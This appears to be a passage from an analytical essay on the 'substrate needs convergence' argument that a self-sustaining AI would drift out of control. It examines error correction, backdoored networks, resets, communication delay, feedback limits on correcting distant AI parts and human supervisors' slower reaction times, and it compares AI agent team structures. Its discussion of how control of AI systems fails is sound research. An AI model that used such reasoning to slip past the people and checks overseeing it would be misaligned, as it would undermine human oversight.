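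Ellen replies that this assumes the disputed point that the AI would still be protecting humans when the time came to act. Another reply, in the discussion of Petillo's summary, is that shutting down might come too late. If the AI had already spread around the world, the parts hardest to switch off would survive the attempt and could multiply.

These replies are reasonable for an AI that notices the problem late. But humans have already noticed it, and an AI could too while still confined to a laboratory, then persuade its operators not to release it. That would fit the theory, since *Substrate Needs Convergence* also concludes that the only safe option is not to build such an AI. Moving industry to other planets challenges step 6 more directly, because it would reduce the overlap between what machines and humans need. Machines that multiplied on Mars wouldn't take farmland from humans unless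 they came back to Earth.

Another objection is that engineers already make complicated systems safe by adding backups. Suppose an AI has ten safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing each year. If they fail independently, all ten will fail in the same year about once in $10^{20}$ years. But suppose a single event, such as a faulty update, can disable all ten, and happens once in 10,000 years on average. The chance of a total failure within 1,000 years is then about 10%.

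Landry gives the example of Boeing's 737 Max, which lost a door panel in flight in 2024 although two earlier crashes had given everyone reason to be careful. He says control fails wherever nobody thought to look. The example shows that small mistakes can combine into a large one, but not that they keep accumulating. Regulators grounded similar aircraft, and inspectors checked them for the same fault. Mistakes accumulate when something favours them, for instance if a factory that skips inspections finishes its aircraft sooner and wins more orders. Ellen adds that backups work well in aviation because the code doesn't constantly change, whereas a self-sustaining AI would keep learning.

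In another exchange, a critic argues that stable values could restrain growth, citing India, where the Hindu majority has never accepted using cattle for meat. Ellen replies that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cows need nearly the same conditions as people, and that virtually every part of the machine population would have to show restraint.

Dismissing 4,000 years as too short is odd, because Landry estimates that substrate-needs convergence would take less than 500. Generations may be a fairer measure than years. At 25 years per generation, 4,000 years is 160 human generations, but machines that replaced themselves every month would pass through 160 generations in just over 13 years. Ellen's point about cows is stronger, since people who protect cattle still get milk and labour from them, while a self-sufficient AI might get nothing from humans. But he asks for too much when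 he requires almost universal restraint, because a society can survive some thieves if it catches them faster than theft spreads.

Critics also say that the theory asserts its main claim without proving it. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes a safe self-sustaining AI as impossible in principle. Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and says a proof of step 5 is beyond the scope of his summary. One reader thinks the argument requires a superintelligence so incompetent that it puts too little effort into watching its parts. Petillo replies that no amount of effort would be enough, but this repeats the unproved claim in step 5.

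When another reader asked for the proof, Ellen answered that it uses an unfamiliar analytical language, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems once did, and that people need to understand the shape of the argument first. Some correct proofs are hard to follow, so the difficulty isn't evidence against the theory. But mathematicians accepted Gödel's theorems because they could check them line by line. Step 5 is a conjecture until independent experts have checked it in the same way.

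### How long it would take

Even if the drift can't be stopped, it may be too slow to matter. One reader of *Deconfusing AI and evolution* expects it might not be measurable before the sun dies. Ellen thinks the drift would kill all humans within hundreds of years at most. He points out that machines could reuse existing code and replace their hardware within days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up.

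These are good reasons to think machines would evolve faster than animals, but they don't establish how fast. Ellen says the calculations are beyond him. He quotes an extrapolation of the energy use associated with technology, which has risen roughly exponentially for about 1,000 years. If the trend continued, the waste heat would make the earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But the same extrapolation would apply to a civilisation without AI, and according to the passage, energy use will collapse first. The argument is about the limits of growth, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly selection would change the parts of an AI.

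### What error correction can and can't do

Computers can almost eliminate copying errors. A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from the contents of a file. If the checksum is 256 bits long and well designed, the chance that a randomly damaged copy will have the same checksum as the original is

$$2^{-256} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{-78}$$

If an AI made a million copies of itself and every one contained an error, the chance that any would pass the check would be about $10^{-71}$. If it made a million faulty copies every second for a billion years, the chance would still be only about $3 \times 10^{-55}$. The AI could delete each faulty copy and replace it with a good one.

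The reader who suggested moving industry to other planets also proposed that copies of an AI could repeatedly check each other's entire software and switch off any that had changed. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* discusses encrypting the building instructions of microscopic self-copying machines, so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole message. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery, likewise recommends designs that small changes reliably break.

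A fault in the hardware could still spread without changing the instructions. Yudkowsky imagines a robot arm that fails to grab one carbon atom and therefore builds another arm with the same defect. Suppose the defect lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. If equal death rates kept the total population constant, the defective machines would need more than 60,000 years to grow from one in a million to half. A tiny advantage may therefore take too long to matter, which answers Ellen's claim that evolution is inevitable unless every variant has exactly zero advantage.

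However, Yudkowsky chose the figure for illustration, and some faults could matter much more. One of his readers describes machines with a safety switch that stops them from copying themselves. A single mutation that disabled the switch could cause a disaster without any further evolution. Encryption and checksums would protect the switch well if it was part of the copied instructions, but less well if it was separate hardware.

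Learning is a harder problem. When the power-station controller learns to hoard spare parts, the AI saves the new settings, calculates a new checksum and sends exact copies to other stations. Every copy passes the check, because a checksum shows only whether a copy matches the saved version, not whether that version is good.

Ellen makes this point with errors that are increasingly hard to detect or correct. A flipped bit is easy to correct by comparing it with a stored original. A harmful sentence is harder to recognise, since a filter that blocks the word "kill" would also block the film title *Kill Bill*. An attacker can alter a neural network so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular input, and finding such a trap may require more computing power than anyone has. In a machine economy, harm could come from interactions between thousands of mines, factories and programs,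 even if each passed its own tests.

He is right that success with flipped bits doesn't guarantee success with the rest. But an AI could prevent the part that judges the others from learning. A reader of *Deconfusing AI and evolution* suggests an unchangeable core that holds the AI's goals and supervises adaptable tools with no autonomy. But according to Ellen's essay, something would have to correct the core's errors, something else would have to correct that, and so on forever. Checksums and backup copies would stop the core's code from changing without an endless series of supervisors. The core could still misjudge a design that its makers never anticipated. Tools that satisfied the core would then spread, whether or not they were safe.

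### Why uncontrolled effects needn't accumulate

Ellen's main argument for step 5, repeated in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), is that evolution works through far more physical effects than any control system can track. But almost everything that people control successfully also involves more physical effects than they can track. A thermostat doesn't track the air molecules in a room, but it keeps the room at 20 degrees because it measures their combined effect. Likewise, an AI could limit how much metal each power station receives without knowing why some stations request more.

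The Price equation shows that corrections to the copies can outweigh selection, a possibility that is missing from the argument. If selection adds two spare parts to the average station's hoard in each round of building, but a limit on new stations' stocks removes three, the average hoard shrinks. The equation has no term for the number of effects that nobody tracks.

An AI could even prevent a trait from spreading without detecting it. Suppose hoarding controllers leave $w$ times as many copies per round as the others, and in every round the AI resets a randomly chosen fraction $r$ of all controllers to settings stored in an archive. While hoarders are rare, each round multiplies their share by about

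$$w(1-r)$$

If hoarders have a 1% advantage and the AI resets 2% of controllers per round, this factor is $1.01 \times 0.98 \approx 0.99$. The hoarders' share then halves about every 68 rounds. If learning turns one controller in 100,000 into a hoarder each round, selection still favours hoarders, but the resets keep their share at about 0.1%, or ten of the 10,000 stations.

The resets also erase useful lessons. If hoarders had a 50% advantage, the AI would have to reset more than a third of its controllers every round, and it would struggle to learn anything that took several rounds. Settings that avoided resets would have an advantage too, like the evasive copies of a rogue program. Ellen likewise argues that an AI with reliable enough constraints might be too rigid to adapt to the world and sustain itself. One of his readers asked at what point that happens, and nobody knows. An AI might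 have to give up only a little adaptability to remain safe, or so much that it can't survive without humans.

Petillo thinks the effects of a powerful AI might be more like the paths of three bodies orbiting each other than the pressure of a gas in a sealed tank. The pressure is predictable because the movements of the gas molecules average out. The paths are much harder to predict because a tiny error in measuring the bodies' positions grows until the forecast is useless. But errors that grow don't necessarily grow in a harmful direction. For example, chaos makes it impossible to forecast London's weather months ahead, but July is still reliably warmer there than January.

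A proof of step 5 would therefore need more than the number of effects. It would have to show that some uncontrolled effects give parts an advantage that their copies inherit for many generations, and that this advantage is large enough to overcome every combination of limits, inspections and resets that an AI could use and still sustain itself. To support step 6 as well, it would have to show that the effects add up to conditions that kill people within a stated time, instead of cancelling out.

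*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* lists similar requirements for selection to produce complex adaptations, which go beyond Lewontin's three conditions. Over many generations, the link between characteristics and reproduction must persist and offspring must inherit accurately. New individuals must also frequently replace a large part of the population. Software can easily meet the requirements for accurate inheritance and rapid replacement.

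A persistent link is harder to guarantee. Ellen himself argues that no variant has a stable advantage, because its effects depend on its surroundings. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against malaria, but this is no benefit where there is no malaria. If the advantages of machine parts also change with their surroundings, selection may push them one way for a few years and then back again. The theory needs at least one kind of advantage that lasts, and the most plausible candidate is a tendency to acquire more energy and materials.

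### How bodies restrain their cells

Animals have a similar problem. A human body contains roughly 30 trillion cells, which vary, divide and pass on their mutations. Cancer develops when selection favours cells that multiply at the body's expense. About four in ten people get cancer, but usually after the age when most people have children. Cells repair damaged DNA or destroy themselves if the damage is too great. The immune system kills many of the cells that do neither, but none of these defences tracks everything a cell does.

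Petillo's summary argues that greater intelligence won't solve the problem, because a more intelligent system needs more components, which can interact in more unforeseen ways. But control doesn't have to weaken as a system grows. Elephants have many times as many cells as humans but don't get cancer many times as often. They have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, while humans have one.

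Ellen thinks this comparison is too favourable to AI. Immune systems evolved because they helped organisms survive and reproduce, but a system that stopped an AI from harming humans would help humans, not the AI. He compares such a system to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove it. In the power-station example, hoarding makes the electricity supply more reliable, so the AI would have no reason to stop it for the sake of its own survival. The only defences would be ones that somebody had deliberately built to protect people.

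This is a serious difference, but selection could remove those defences only if versions without them could multiply. A singleton that inspected every new design might prevent that for a long time. If several AIs were competing, any that dropped the defences could grow faster than the rest.

Bodies have another protection that a singleton would lack. Every person begins as a single cell, so a tumour almost always dies with the patient and the next generation starts without it. An AI could imitate this by periodically rebuilding all its parts from an archived version, but it would lose whatever it had learned since. The human species survives cancer because each tumour kills only one person, whereas if a singleton's defences failed, no other AI could stop its equivalent of a tumour from spreading.

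## What communication delay does to a spread-out AI

A singleton can correct a faulty power-station controller only after news of the fault has arrived, and the correction then has to travel back. Both trips take longer if its parts are far apart. Delay could therefore slow any thinking that several sites have to do together, and could let a distant part go badly wrong before the rest can respond.

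### The ratio of delay to processing time

No signal travels faster than light, so the size of an AI sets a minimum delay between its parts. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future of technology, gives two formulas for a sphere of radius $R$ in his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*:

$$t_{\text{max}} = \frac{2R}{c}, \qquad t_{\text{mean}} = \frac{36R}{35c}$$

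Here $c$ is the speed of light, $t_{\text{max}}$ is the time a signal takes to cross the sphere, and $t_{\text{mean}}$ is the average time a signal takes between two points chosen at random. For a sphere the size of the Earth, $t_{\text{max}}$ is about 42 milliseconds and $t_{\text{mean}}$ is about 22 milliseconds.

In practice, messages go around the Earth instead of through it, mostly by cable. Sandberg (2018) says in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that signals in optical fibre typically travel at 70% of the speed of light. A message to the opposite side of the planet, 20,000 km away, takes about 100 milliseconds even if the cable follows the shortest route.

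Whether that is a long time depends on how much work the AI could have done while it waited. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this with a ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{speed} \times \text{time}}$$

The length is the size of the system, the speed is how fast its signals travel, and the time is how long one processing step takes. If $S$ is 1, a signal crosses the system in one processing step.

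| System | Delay | One step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | A few to 100 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds (a neuron firing 100 times a second) | 0.1 to 10 |
| Microprocessor | 0.3 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Gigahertz processors on opposite sides of the Earth | 100 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond | 100 million |

A brain works well with a ratio of up to 10. To stay within that ratio, a computer with one-nanosecond steps would need signals to cross it within 10 nanoseconds, and light travels only three metres in that time. If each part also needed an answer within 10 nanoseconds, the computer could be only a metre and a half wide.

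The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a step. A language model takes many millions of processor cycles to write a word. If it writes a word every 20 milliseconds, it writes five words in the time a message takes to cross the Earth. Measured in words, the ratio is therefore 5, which is within the brain's range. Likewise, a human mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, so Sandberg calculates that a mind thinking at human speed could be 30,000 km wide before delays held it back. Such a mind could just about spread around the Earth by cable. A mind a thousand times faster would have to fit within 30 km, and one a million times faster within 30 metres.

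### Which thinking has to stay in one place

Suppose a language model has 100 layers, each of which needs the output of the one before, and writes a word in 20 milliseconds when all the layers are in one building. If the odd-numbered layers were in Spain and the even-numbered ones in New Zealand, each word would need about 100 crossings of 100 milliseconds each and take about ten seconds. If the first 50 layers were in Spain and the rest in New Zealand, each word would need only two crossings, one to pass on the halfway result and one to return the word, and would take 220 milliseconds. If each country had a complete copy of the model, neither copy would have to wait for the other.

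The 50–50 split is eleven times slower for a single letter, but an insurer with thousands of letters to answer might not notice. While one half of the model waited for the other half to respond about one letter, it could work on others. The delay would then make each answer arrive later without reducing the number of letters answered per day.

A rough formula covers jobs of this kind. If a job needs $T$ hours of computing and its owner divides it equally among $N$ sites, it takes about

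$$\frac{T}{N} + kL$$

where $L$ is the delay for one crossing and $k$ is the number of crossings that have to happen one after another. Take a job of 1,000 hours, 100 sites and a delay of 100 milliseconds. With 100 successive crossings, the job takes ten hours and ten seconds. With ten million crossings, it takes nearly 12 days, most of it spent waiting. Dividing the job is worthwhile up to about 36 million crossings, after which a single site would finish sooner.

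Some jobs need few rounds of communication between distant processors. Sandberg gives the example of adding up a long list of numbers. Many processors can each add a pair, then combine the results in pairs, so a million numbers need only 20 rounds. By contrast, calculating where three orbiting bodies will be next year requires working through the months in between, and each step depends on the last. If an AI spread that calculation around the world, the extra processors wouldn't speed it up, and communication delay would slow it down a lot.

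Animal brains also have to cope with communication delay. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, signals take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Larger brains compensate by grouping neurons with similar functions into closely connected modules, with far fewer connections over long distances. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards this specialisation as a way to cope with size rather than a sign of greater intelligence. But the long connections matter a lot. In a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas tended to have higher IQs. An AI that cut most of its long-distance links would save time and cable but might think less well as a whole.

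Packing everything into one room isn't always possible, because computers produce heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a solid ball of processors giving off 100 watts per cubic centimetre, cooled only by radiation from its surface, would melt if its radius exceeded 29 cm. With the power density of a human brain, the radius could be 2 km. Pumped coolant allows larger machines, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the wiring. Running more slowly also allows a much larger machine. In one of the post's examples, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat by a factor of 1,000. A slower machine also tolerates more delay, because each step takes longer.

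The 1999 paper illustrates these pressures with Zeus, an imaginary spherical computer with a radius of 9,000 km. Its smallest units switch in a trillionth of a second, so a unit can be only 0.3 mm wide if signals are to cross it in one step. For Zeus as a whole, the ratio of signal delay to switching time is around 40 billion. Only about one link in 100 is long, but the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Sandberg suggests that such a machine could still act as one mind if it had many levels, as people do. Low-level systems in the brain handle most tasks quickly, and slower, higher ones step in when needed.

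Distant parts of a spread-out AI would always act on slightly old information. Suppose there is one spare turbine left, and the AI's sites in Spain and New Zealand each promise it to a different power station within the same tenth of a second. The AI could prevent this by making every site wait for confirmation, but that would slow them all down. It could also allocate turbines to regions in advance, or let the sites make promises and settle the conflicts later. Human companies use all three methods. A large enough AI would need budgets, local authority and procedures for settling disputes, and might work more like a society than a single mind.

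### Whether fast minds would drift apart

According to one argument, very fast minds would be unable to stay united. When messengers took months to cross a continent, people changed their words and customs faster than news of the changes could spread, so languages and cultures split. The telegraph and the internet reversed this by making messages fast compared with thought. AIs that thought a million times faster than people would experience a year about every 30 seconds, so distant sites would again seem remote. At a billion times human speed, according to the argument, global governments and strong singletons would be unlikely or impossible.

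The effect of speed on waiting times is easy to calculate, using a delay of 100 milliseconds:

| Speed of thought compared with humans | How long a message across the Earth seems to take |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 100 seconds |
| 1 million times | 28 hours |
| 1 billion times | 3 years |

The delay in the middle row is not very alarming. Two friends whose letters take a day to arrive don't become strangers. The argument's comparisons for this level of delay are the Roman Empire and America before the Civil War, but Rome governed Egypt for centuries with letters that took weeks to arrive. Latin eventually split into French, Spanish and other languages, mostly after the western empire had collapsed. So a political unit can survive delays long enough for its culture to vary. The delay in the last row is more worrying, since people can change a great deal in three years.

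How far two sites drift apart depends on how much each changes while a message is in transit, and a mind that thinks fast doesn't necessarily change fast. It could spend a subjective century on a mathematical problem without altering its goals. AIs can also exchange exact copies of their software and check them using the error-correction methods in the previous section, whereas Roman provinces could not copy each other's customs perfectly.

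Critics also object that the argument conflates latency and bandwidth. Both get worse from the point of view of a fast mind. At a million times human speed, a gigabit-per-second connection carries only 1,000 bits per subjective second. But an AI can increase bandwidth by laying more cables, while faster signals can't reduce latency any further once they travel at the speed of light. Sandberg makes the same distinction, noting that bandwidth can still grow a lot while transmission speed is already close to its limit.

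Bandwidth could still become a problem for large numbers of fast minds. Suppose each mind learns one gigabyte of new information per subjective day and wants to share all of it. At a million times human speed, a subjective day lasts 86 milliseconds, so each mind needs about 93 gigabits per second. Google's transatlantic Dunant cable, which can carry about 250 terabits per second, could serve roughly 2,700 of them. A larger population would have to share summaries, and its members might then diverge because they knew different things.

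Many tasks would also make a fast mind wait. Wheat takes months to grow and concrete takes days to harden, however quickly the farmer or builder thinks. An AI that managed farms on four continents could consult all of them thousands of times a day and lose nothing by it. It could pause between decisions, or run on slow, cheap computers. There is no reason to assume that waiting would make it impatient, as it does humans.

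### Humans wait longer

Delay would make a spread-out AI worse than the same hardware in one room, but humans are spread out too. Someone in Spain who phones a colleague in New Zealand has the same 100 milliseconds of delay, on top of the time people need to speak, listen and think. Even face to face, people typically leave about 200 milliseconds between one speaker and the next, which is long enough for a message to travel to the other side of the Earth and back.

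The difference grows with the amount of information. A person needs about 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word report. The same text is a file of about 30 kilobytes, which a gigabit connection can send in a fraction of a millisecond, so distance accounts for nearly all of the 100 milliseconds it takes to arrive. The receiving AI still has to process the report, but a current language model can do that in seconds.

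Agreement between distant sites might take several rounds of questions and answers. If a planet-wide AI needed ten rounds between its two most distant sites, it would spend two seconds waiting for signals. A company with offices in both places might need ten emails, which would probably take more than a week. The AI could be very inefficient and still reach its decision first.

Humans have an advantage when they are present and the AI isn't. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so an astronaut on Mars could close a leaking valve before an AI on Earth learned of the leak. The AI could remove this advantage by putting a computer on Mars and letting it make its own decisions. So the length of the delay matters less to a spread-out AI than which decisions it makes centrally.

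A more compact AI would be a tougher rival for a spread-out AI than humans would. Sandberg reports estimates that being one millisecond faster in financial markets can be worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. A trading program on the other side of the world would lose to one beside the exchange, but human traders would lose to both.

### Correcting a distant part

Delay is a greater danger when something goes wrong at a distant site and gets worse by itself. Let $x$ be how far the site has strayed from its plan, in either direction, and suppose that this deviation grows at rate $a$ if nobody intervenes. The centre orders a correction in proportion to the deviation, but its information and orders take time, so the correction at any moment depends on the deviation a time $\tau$ earlier:

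$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

The gain, $k$, measures how strongly the centre responds. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that no value of $k$ can stabilise this system if $\tau$ is $1/a$ or more. Simple proportional feedback can therefore work only if

$$a\tau < 1$$

An uncorrected deviation grows to about 2.7 times its original size in a time of $1/a$. If the deviation doubles every day, $a$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 per day, and the delay has to be less than 35 hours. If it doubles every second, the limit is 1.4 seconds. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so no controller of this kind on Earth could manage such a process on the Moon.

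A stronger response makes the problem worse. The gain has to be greater than $a$, or the corrections can't keep up with the growth. But a strong correction continues after the deviation has gone, because the centre is still reacting to old figures, and this pushes the site too far the other way. The centre then overcorrects in the opposite direction. For a given gain, the delay has to be less than

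$$\hat\tau = \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2 - a^2}}$$

For a deviation that doubles daily, this gives:

| Gain | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 32 hours |
| 2 times the growth rate | 21 hours |
| 10 times the growth rate | 5 hours |

A centre that responds gently can tolerate almost 35 hours of delay, but it takes a long time to bring the site back to its plan. To bring it back quickly, the centre needs more recent information.

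A similar limit applies to balancing a stick on the palm of a hand. According to *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021), a standard controller that reacts to the stick's angle and how fast it is tipping can keep the stick upright with a delay of up to $\sqrt{2l/g}$, where $l$ is the stick's length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. That is 0.45 seconds for a one-metre stick with its weight at the top and 0.14 seconds for a 10 cm one. People take roughly 0.2 seconds to react to what they see, which helps explain why they can balance a broom but not a pencil.

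The equation leaves out most of what could happen in a real AI. It describes one deviation growing at a constant rate, but a distant site could go wrong in several ways at once, and growth usually slows as resources run out. It also assumes the centre can make corrections of any size. If its corrections are limited, a deviation may grow too large to reverse even when the delay is short.

The limit also doesn't apply directly to rogue programs that the centre wants to exterminate. Overcorrection is harmful when a site has to stay close to a plan, but deleting too many rogue copies does no harm. A strong enough clean-up could therefore succeed after a longer delay, though it would have more copies to delete. A program that doubled daily would have 128 times as many copies after a week.

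### What prediction changes

The centre can do better if it uses past measurements as well as the latest one. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, cite a proof that, for a process with a single growing deviation, no fixed linear controller can cope with every delay from zero to a maximum above $2/a$. This limit is 69 hours for a deviation that doubles daily, which is twice the limit for simple proportional feedback. A fixed linear controller can use past measurements, but it follows the same rule whatever the delay turns out to be.

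If the centre knows the delay exactly, it can do better still by predicting where the site will be when the correction takes effect. The method that Kunisch and Rodrigues use looks like this in the simple case:

$$x_p(t+\tau) = e^{a\tau}\,\hat x(t) + \int_t^{t+\tau} e^{a(t+\tau-s)}\,u(s-\tau)\,ds$$

Here $\hat x(t)$ is the centre's estimate of the present deviation and $x_p(t+\tau)$ is its prediction of the deviation at time $t+\tau$. The first term is what the deviation would grow into without intervention. The second adds the effect of corrections, $u$, that the centre has ordered but that haven't yet taken effect. Counting them keeps the centre from ordering the same correction twice. With a perfect model and estimate, the centre can stabilise the site however long the delay.

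In practice, errors in the estimate grow along with the deviation during the delay. If the deviation doubles daily and the delay is a week, an error of one unit in the estimate becomes 128 units in the prediction. If the growth rate is also 10% higher than the centre believes, an uncorrected deviation will be about 62% larger than predicted after a week, even if the initial estimate was exact. Prediction therefore removes the fixed limit on delay, but longer delays require more accurate estimates.

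An AI might predict its own parts unusually well. If the centre has a copy of the program that a distant site runs, it can run that copy to see what the site would do in a given situation. Human managers can't do this with their employees. But the centre would still have to guess what the site had encountered since its last message, and a site that learned from its experience might no longer behave like the copy.

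### Why noticing takes longer than signalling

The delay in these formulas is the total time between a change at the site and the effect of the correction, including the time to detect the problem, decide what to do, send the signals and carry out the correction. The shortest doubling time that simple feedback can handle is about 0.69 times this delay.

| Source of the delay | Total delay | Shortest manageable doubling time |
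|---|---|---|
| Signals to the other side of the Earth and back by fibre | 0.2 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Signals to the Moon and back | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| An hour to notice and respond | 1 hour | 42 minutes |
| A month to notice and respond | 30 days | 21 days |

On Earth, light-speed delay alone would defeat simple feedback only if a problem doubled more than seven times a second. Software might grow that fast in some circumstances, but factories, mines and power stations can't. The centre is much more likely to lose control because it doesn't recognise a problem or takes too long to decide how to respond. Nuclear warning systems have the same difficulty. A warning can travel between Islamabad and Delhi in milliseconds, but Sandberg points out that a missile takes only five minutes, which leaves people very little time to decide whether an alarm is genuine.

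An empire can't hold a province that can raise an army before troops arrive from the capital. Sandberg notes that one solution is to give local governors the power to respond. A spread-out AI could likewise put a controller at each site that reacts within a millisecond, while the centre sets the rules and inspects the results. The centre would then have to keep up with changes in the controllers instead of changes in every machine. This would be much easier if the controllers' rules seldom changed, but harder if the controllers learned on the job and selection acted on what they learned, as the theory of substrate-needs convergence assumes.

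Automatic limits are another solution. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, without waiting for a person to decide. Such limits act quickly but catch only the kinds of trouble their designers specified in advance. For example, an AI could cut off any site that used more than its allowance of electricity, but this would not catch a site that poisoned a river while staying within its allowance.

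Humans who supervise AI have a worse version of the same difficulty. A manager who reads a report every morning and gets changes made by the next morning may be responding to events from two days earlier. She can't use simple feedback to control anything that doubles faster than about every 33 hours. An AI supervisor that checked every minute and took another minute to act could handle a problem that doubled every 83 seconds, even from the other side of the world.

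## Whether decentralised groups outperform centralised ones

Delay limits how often the parts of a spread-out AI can consult each other, but constant consultation isn't always an advantage, even without delay. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 programs looking for a faster way to settle flood claims. If they share every result immediately, they can all use a good method soon after one of them finds it. But they may then all work on improving that method, and none will look for a better one that is slower at first. If the programs work alone, a few may find the better method, but hundreds will waste time on the same dead ends.

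The organisation theorist James March described this as a balance between exploration (looking for new possibilities) and exploitation (making the most of known ones).

### Islands that rarely trade

Programmers who use evolutionary algorithms have had this problem for decades. An algorithm that keeps copying its best candidates can soon fill its population with near-identical descendants of a single candidate. A common remedy is the island model, which divides the population into groups that evolve separately and exchange members only occasionally.

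If a newcomer in a single population of 1,000 programs leaves twice as many copies as the others, its descendants make up half the population after ten generations. The programs could instead be divided among ten islands of 100, arranged in a ring, with each island sending a copy of its best program to the next every 50 generations. The newcomer's descendants would then take over their own island just as quickly, but they would need at least 400 generations to reach the last one. Until then, the islands they haven't reached can find different solutions.

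Islands also give the search more chances. Suppose a population has a 20% chance of finding the best design and otherwise gets stuck on a worse one. With ten such populations searching separately, the chance that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, and migration can then spread it to the rest. But small populations search less thoroughly. If dividing one population into ten islands cuts the chance to 2% per island, the islands together have only an 18% chance, slightly less than the undivided population's 20%.

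FunSearch, a 2023 forerunner of AlphaEvolve, divided programs written by a language model into separate groups called islands. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. The search was decentralised, but its operators still chose how programs were scored and when islands were reset.

### What happens when people copy each other

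In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 people working on the same problem. A solution was a string of 20 ones and zeros, and each digit's effect on the score depended on five others, so improving one part could spoil another. In each round, anyone who saw that a contact had a better solution copied it, and everyone else tried a small change to their own. When all 100 could see each other, their scores rose quickly but levelled off early. Scores rose more slowly but ended higher when people stood in a line and could see only their neighbours. On simple problems, where every improvement led towards the same best solution, copying did not lower the well-connected group's final scores.

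The simulated people followed a fixed rule, but real people might notice that they were all doing the same thing. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with 144 students in Montpellier. Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. To get beyond the third stage of either path, a student needed the third ingredient from both.

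The students worked in 24 groups of six. In half the groups, everyone saw the other five players' results after every attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own partner.

| | Fully connected groups | Groups of three pairs |
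|---|---|---|
| Reached the third stage of path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Reached the third stage of path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Reached both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that reached both went on to combine them. All seven were groups of pairs, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 440 if the structure had made no difference. The fully connected groups scored better early on, but they found their best remedies after 35 attempts on average and then stopped improving. In almost 70% of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. Copying was sensible for each player, but it meant that nobody was left to explore the other path.

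Isolation didn't always work. Five groups of pairs failed, and in three of them all three pairs happened to choose the same path. Derex and Boyd also made copying very easy. Outside a laboratory, a small isolated group can lose a skill when the only person who has it dies, so Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reaches the same conclusion.

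In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, the result was the opposite, and well-connected groups did better on a problem with many peaks. Derex and Boyd explain that its players searched a map and could jump to any point at any time, so a group on a low peak could escape with one lucky guess. In the remedy game, a player who had ignored path B for 40 attempts couldn't jump to its third stage.

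The best structure also depends on whether people are looking for facts or theories. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave a complex problem to networks of 16 people. In networks where a person's contacts were also connected to each other, people found a wider range of facts but came up with a narrower range of theories.

| Problem | What tends to work best |
|---|---|
| Small improvements all lead to one best solution | Close communication |
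| There are many peaks, but a searcher can jump to any of them | Close communication |
| Inventions build on earlier ones and later combine | Small groups with occasional contact |
| The group needs to collect facts | Tightly knit groups |
| The group needs to think of explanations | Loosely knit groups |

### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together without checking them. In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralised team debate until they agree, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, and set out to give teams and single agents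 equal computing budgets. The average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks were:

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Decentralised team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

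The task mattered much more than whether the team had a leader. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation, but making a wall in Minecraft is not. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could see, and a third do the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages.

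Across all six sets of tasks, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6% and centralised teams 46.3%. These differences are tiny. Single agents also got nearly three times as many successes as decentralised teams from the same amount of text. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) finds a clearer pattern in the wider literature, where central supervision does best on structured software tasks with a clear test of success and decentralised coordination does best on open-ended exploration.

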